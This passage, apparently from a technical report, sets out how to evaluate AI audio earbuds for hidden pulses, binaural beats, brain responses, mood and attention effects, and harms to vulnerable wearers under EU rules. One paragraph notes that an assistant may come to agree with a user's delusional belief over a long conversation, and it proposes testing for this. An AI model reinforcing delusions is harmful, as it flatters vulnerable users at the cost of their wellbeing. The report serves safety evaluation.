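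The loudness of speech varies mostly at the rate of its syllables, about four or five a second, and never quite regularly, so the spectrum of its loudness has a broad hump. For music, that spectrum has sharp peaks at the tempo and its multiples, such as 2, 4 and 8 Hz at 120 beats a minute. A hidden pulse would stand out as a peak that fits neither pattern or stays at the same rate across unrelated songs.

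The method can find pulses too faint to hear. Five minutes of sound gives 60,000 loudness readings. If loudness varies at random by 20% from one reading to the next, the error in the height of a peak is about 0.2 × √(2/60,000), or 0.12%. A pulse with a depth of 1% would be more than eight times that error. Listeners usually need a depth of several per cent to notice a pulse in steady noise. Real music is less random, so in practice the faintest pulse the method can find will be somewhat stronger than calculated here.

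Step 5 detects binaural beats. Neither channel of a binaural beat pulses, but adding the channels together produces a monaural beat, which does pulse. A peak that appears in the sum but in neither channel therefore indicates a binaural beat. Ordinary stereo music also differs between the ears, but the differences rarely change at one constant rate for minutes.

An auditor could miss a pulse if the device adjusts it to the wearer's own alpha rhythm, because the rate will drift and the peak in the spectrum will spread out. If the rate drifts across a 1 Hz range during five minutes, the peak spreads over about 300 steps of the spectrum, which makes the 1% pulse in the example impossible to find. Analysing two-second stretches and averaging their power solves most of this problem. The auditor should also ask for the device's log of when it played each timed sound.

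EU rules now require machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, and some companies add them as a faint signal that people cannot hear. Auditors may mistake this signal for a subliminal technique, so device makers should describe the mark to them or supply the same audio without it.

Finally, the auditor should check for tones above about 16,000 Hz, which many adults cannot hear. The claim that inaudible beats improve thinking rests on weak experiments from one group, but the check takes only a few extra minutes.

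### 5. EEG with a control that should work

If the audit finds a steady pulse, an EEG test can show whether the brain responds to it. About 20 volunteers would hear the device's audio, the same audio with the pulse removed, and a monaural beat at the same rate and loudness. The monaural beat is a positive control, which should produce a response if the equipment works. Without it, a laboratory with poor electrodes or the wrong analysis could miss a real response and declare the device harmless.

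| Response to the monaural beat | Response to the device's audio | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The recording is unreliable; repeat it |
| Yes | No | Any response to the device is too small for this method to detect |
| Yes | Yes | The brain responds to the pulse; whether this matters needs a trial |

The evaluator must look for a narrow peak at exactly the pulse rate, because averaging over a whole band can hide a clear response. The positive control works best near 40 Hz. For a 10 Hz pulse, the evaluator should expect a smaller response and stronger natural brain rhythms, and plan for more volunteers or longer recordings.

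Even a clear peak supports only the claim that the brain responds to the pulse. Testing whether the pulse also entrains brain rhythms would be a research project, and a safety evaluation rarely needs the result. The pulse matters to the wearer if it changes their mood or performance, and a trial can measure those changes without identifying the mechanism.

### 6. A blinded trial of mood and attention

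The trial should compare the device's audio with a sham that is identical except for the suspected feature. If the audit found a 16 Hz pulse in the music, the sham is the same music at the same loudness with the pulse flattened. The trial should be double-blind, and participants should guess at the end which version they had, because if the blinding failed, their expectations could explain the result.

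Preregistration means publishing the planned outcomes and analysis before collecting data. It prevents researchers from testing three beats on eight outcomes and reporting only the one positive result. A mood rating and a timed test of attention or reasoning are enough as main outcomes. Both are necessary because a beat might make people feel more focused while they think less well. Measuring both during the sound and again half an hour later would show whether any effect lasts.

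Researchers running a safety trial need an equivalence test to conclude that the effect is small. With the limit set at d = 0.2, they call the effect negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval around the measured difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test allows a 5% risk of error at each end.

The number of people follows from the standard error, which is √(2/n) with n people in each group. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured difference. If the true effect is zero, the measured difference will lie within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power the limit must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors away from zero:

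0.2 = 2.93 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.93² / 0.2² ≈ 430 per group.

With 430 people in each group, the standard error is 0.068 and the interval extends 0.112 either way. The device passes if the measured difference is smaller than 0.088. A difference of 0.10 would fail, even though it would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

| Limit (d) | People per group, 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 |
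| 0.3 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 1,710 |
| 0.02 | 42,800 |

These numbers apply only if the true effect is exactly zero. If it is 0.1, still within the limit, the device will pass a trial with 430 people per group only about 43% of the time. Requiring equivalence on both main outcomes also makes passing harder. If the two outcomes are unrelated, an 80% chance of passing both requires about 530 people per group, before allowing for dropouts.

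A design in which everyone hears both versions needs far fewer people for effects that end with the sound. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 215 people in total are enough for the limit of 0.2. The order of the two versions has to be random. People improve at the attention test with practice, so they should practise it beforehand.

The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Suppose 5% of a device's wearers have anxiety scores above a clinical threshold, and the device raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 7.4% will then be above the threshold, which is about 240,000 more people among ten million wearers. Someone who finds that unacceptable would need to set a lower limit and run a larger trial.

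Only a company with a large user base can test a limit as low as 0.02. Regulators could therefore ask the company for the results of comparisons it has already run, including results on mood and complaints, before paying for their own trial.

### People at higher risk

An average can hide harm to a minority. If one wearer in a hundred gets worse by one standard deviation and the other 99 do not change, the average shifts by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the equivalence test will pass the device almost as often as if it harmed nobody. The Commission assesses manipulation mainly by its effect on an average member of the targeted group, but allows authorities to look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. A safety evaluation should likewise look at individual wearers as well as the average.

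Flashing light triggers epileptic seizures much more often than sound does, so an evaluation should test glasses, screens and indicator lights first. Sound triggers seizures so rarely that no trial of practical size could detect the effect, and deliberately provoking seizures would be unethical outside a hospital. If the device keeps the last ten minutes of its audio output on the wearer's own phone, a neurologist can look for a pattern after a seizure.

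Evaluators should apply the lower WHO–ITU sound limit for children to any device children are likely to wear. The Commission warns that children form attachments to AI more easily than adults. UNESCO advises against using neurotechnology to optimise the performance of healthy children, which would rule out "focus" headbands for ordinary schoolwork. Trials should start with adults and include teenagers only if the adult results raise no concerns.

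**Psychosis.** Some people hear voices or believe that devices are sending them messages, and an unseen voice in the ear could plausibly make this worse. Nobody has tested this with wearables. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was more than half a million people at the time. Any popular assistant will therefore talk to many people in this state, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

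Evaluators can test the assistant without involving patients by having actors or simulated users voice a delusional belief over a long spoken conversation. Psychiatrists who do not know which system they are hearing then rate whether its replies reinforce the belief. The conversation should be long because an assistant may respond well at first and later begin to agree with the belief. As a simple precaution, the device could play a distinct tone before it speaks, which would help wearers tell its voice from others.

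The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers those who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission states that loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, although exploiting it may still break the general ban on manipulation. Lonely people are likely users of a talking device, so the four-week trial should recruit enough of them for a separate analysis.

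### Monitoring and retesting

The Commission expects systems to be monitored and to comply with the Act throughout their life. Continued monitoring also makes scientific sense for a device that learns, because the device may have changed within a month of passing its tests.

The most informative method is a permanent comparison group. The company keeps a random 1% of consenting users on the neutral version and asks everyone the same few questions each month about mood, sleep, headaches and time spent alone. Ten million consenting users would give a comparison group of 100,000. If one in ten answers, the company can detect a harm of about 0.03 standard deviations, or show that any difference between the groups is smaller than about that. People who feel bad may stop answering, so the company should report response rates for both groups.

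The AI Act exempts research done before a product's release, including research on manipulative techniques, but not testing in real-world conditions. In the United States, the FDA lets wellness products suggest that the wearer see a health professional, as long as the message doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A monitoring programme can therefore refer people for help without the earbuds being regulated as a medical device.

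The output audit is easy to automate, so a company can run it on each release, and monthly for systems that learn continuously. The company should run a new trial against the neutral version when an update introduces a new voice, a new outcome to optimise or a new body signal, because these change the likely harms, but not when it only fixes a bug.

### Whether to test for entrainment at all

There is a good case for leaving brain rhythms out of safety evaluations. Grady (2022), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that fears of AI mind control are unfounded and that a ban on subliminal techniques would hold back legitimate products. The evidence on binaural beats gives this argument some support. However, Grady was criticising an early draft of the Act, and the final ban also covers manipulation that people notice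 but cannot resist, which is better supported by evidence than subliminal manipulation by sound.

Testing for entrainment could also cause needless alarm. Almost any rhythmic sound produces a brain response, so an evaluator who looks for one will find it, and the headline "AI earbuds alter brain waves" could be true even if the earbuds affected the brain no more than a metronome does. A clean result could give false reassurance, because a company could publish it and skip the longer, more expensive trial of its assistant's voice. An evaluator who can fund only one trial should test the voice.

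Most of these objections don't apply to the output audit. It takes an engineer a day or two, needs no volunteers, and uses the same recordings as the sound-level test. It can show that a track sold as "binaural" contains no beat, or that a seller has hidden a pulse in the audio. It is also a safeguard in case the current evidence is wrong, or a device that adapts to each wearer produces an effect that small trials of fixed tracks did not detect.

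A sensible rule is to audit every device and run the EEG test only when there is a reason, such as the audit finding a steady pulse, the device timing its sounds to the wearer's brain waves, or the maker advertising entrainment. A maker that advertises entrainment should pay for the test and publish the result.
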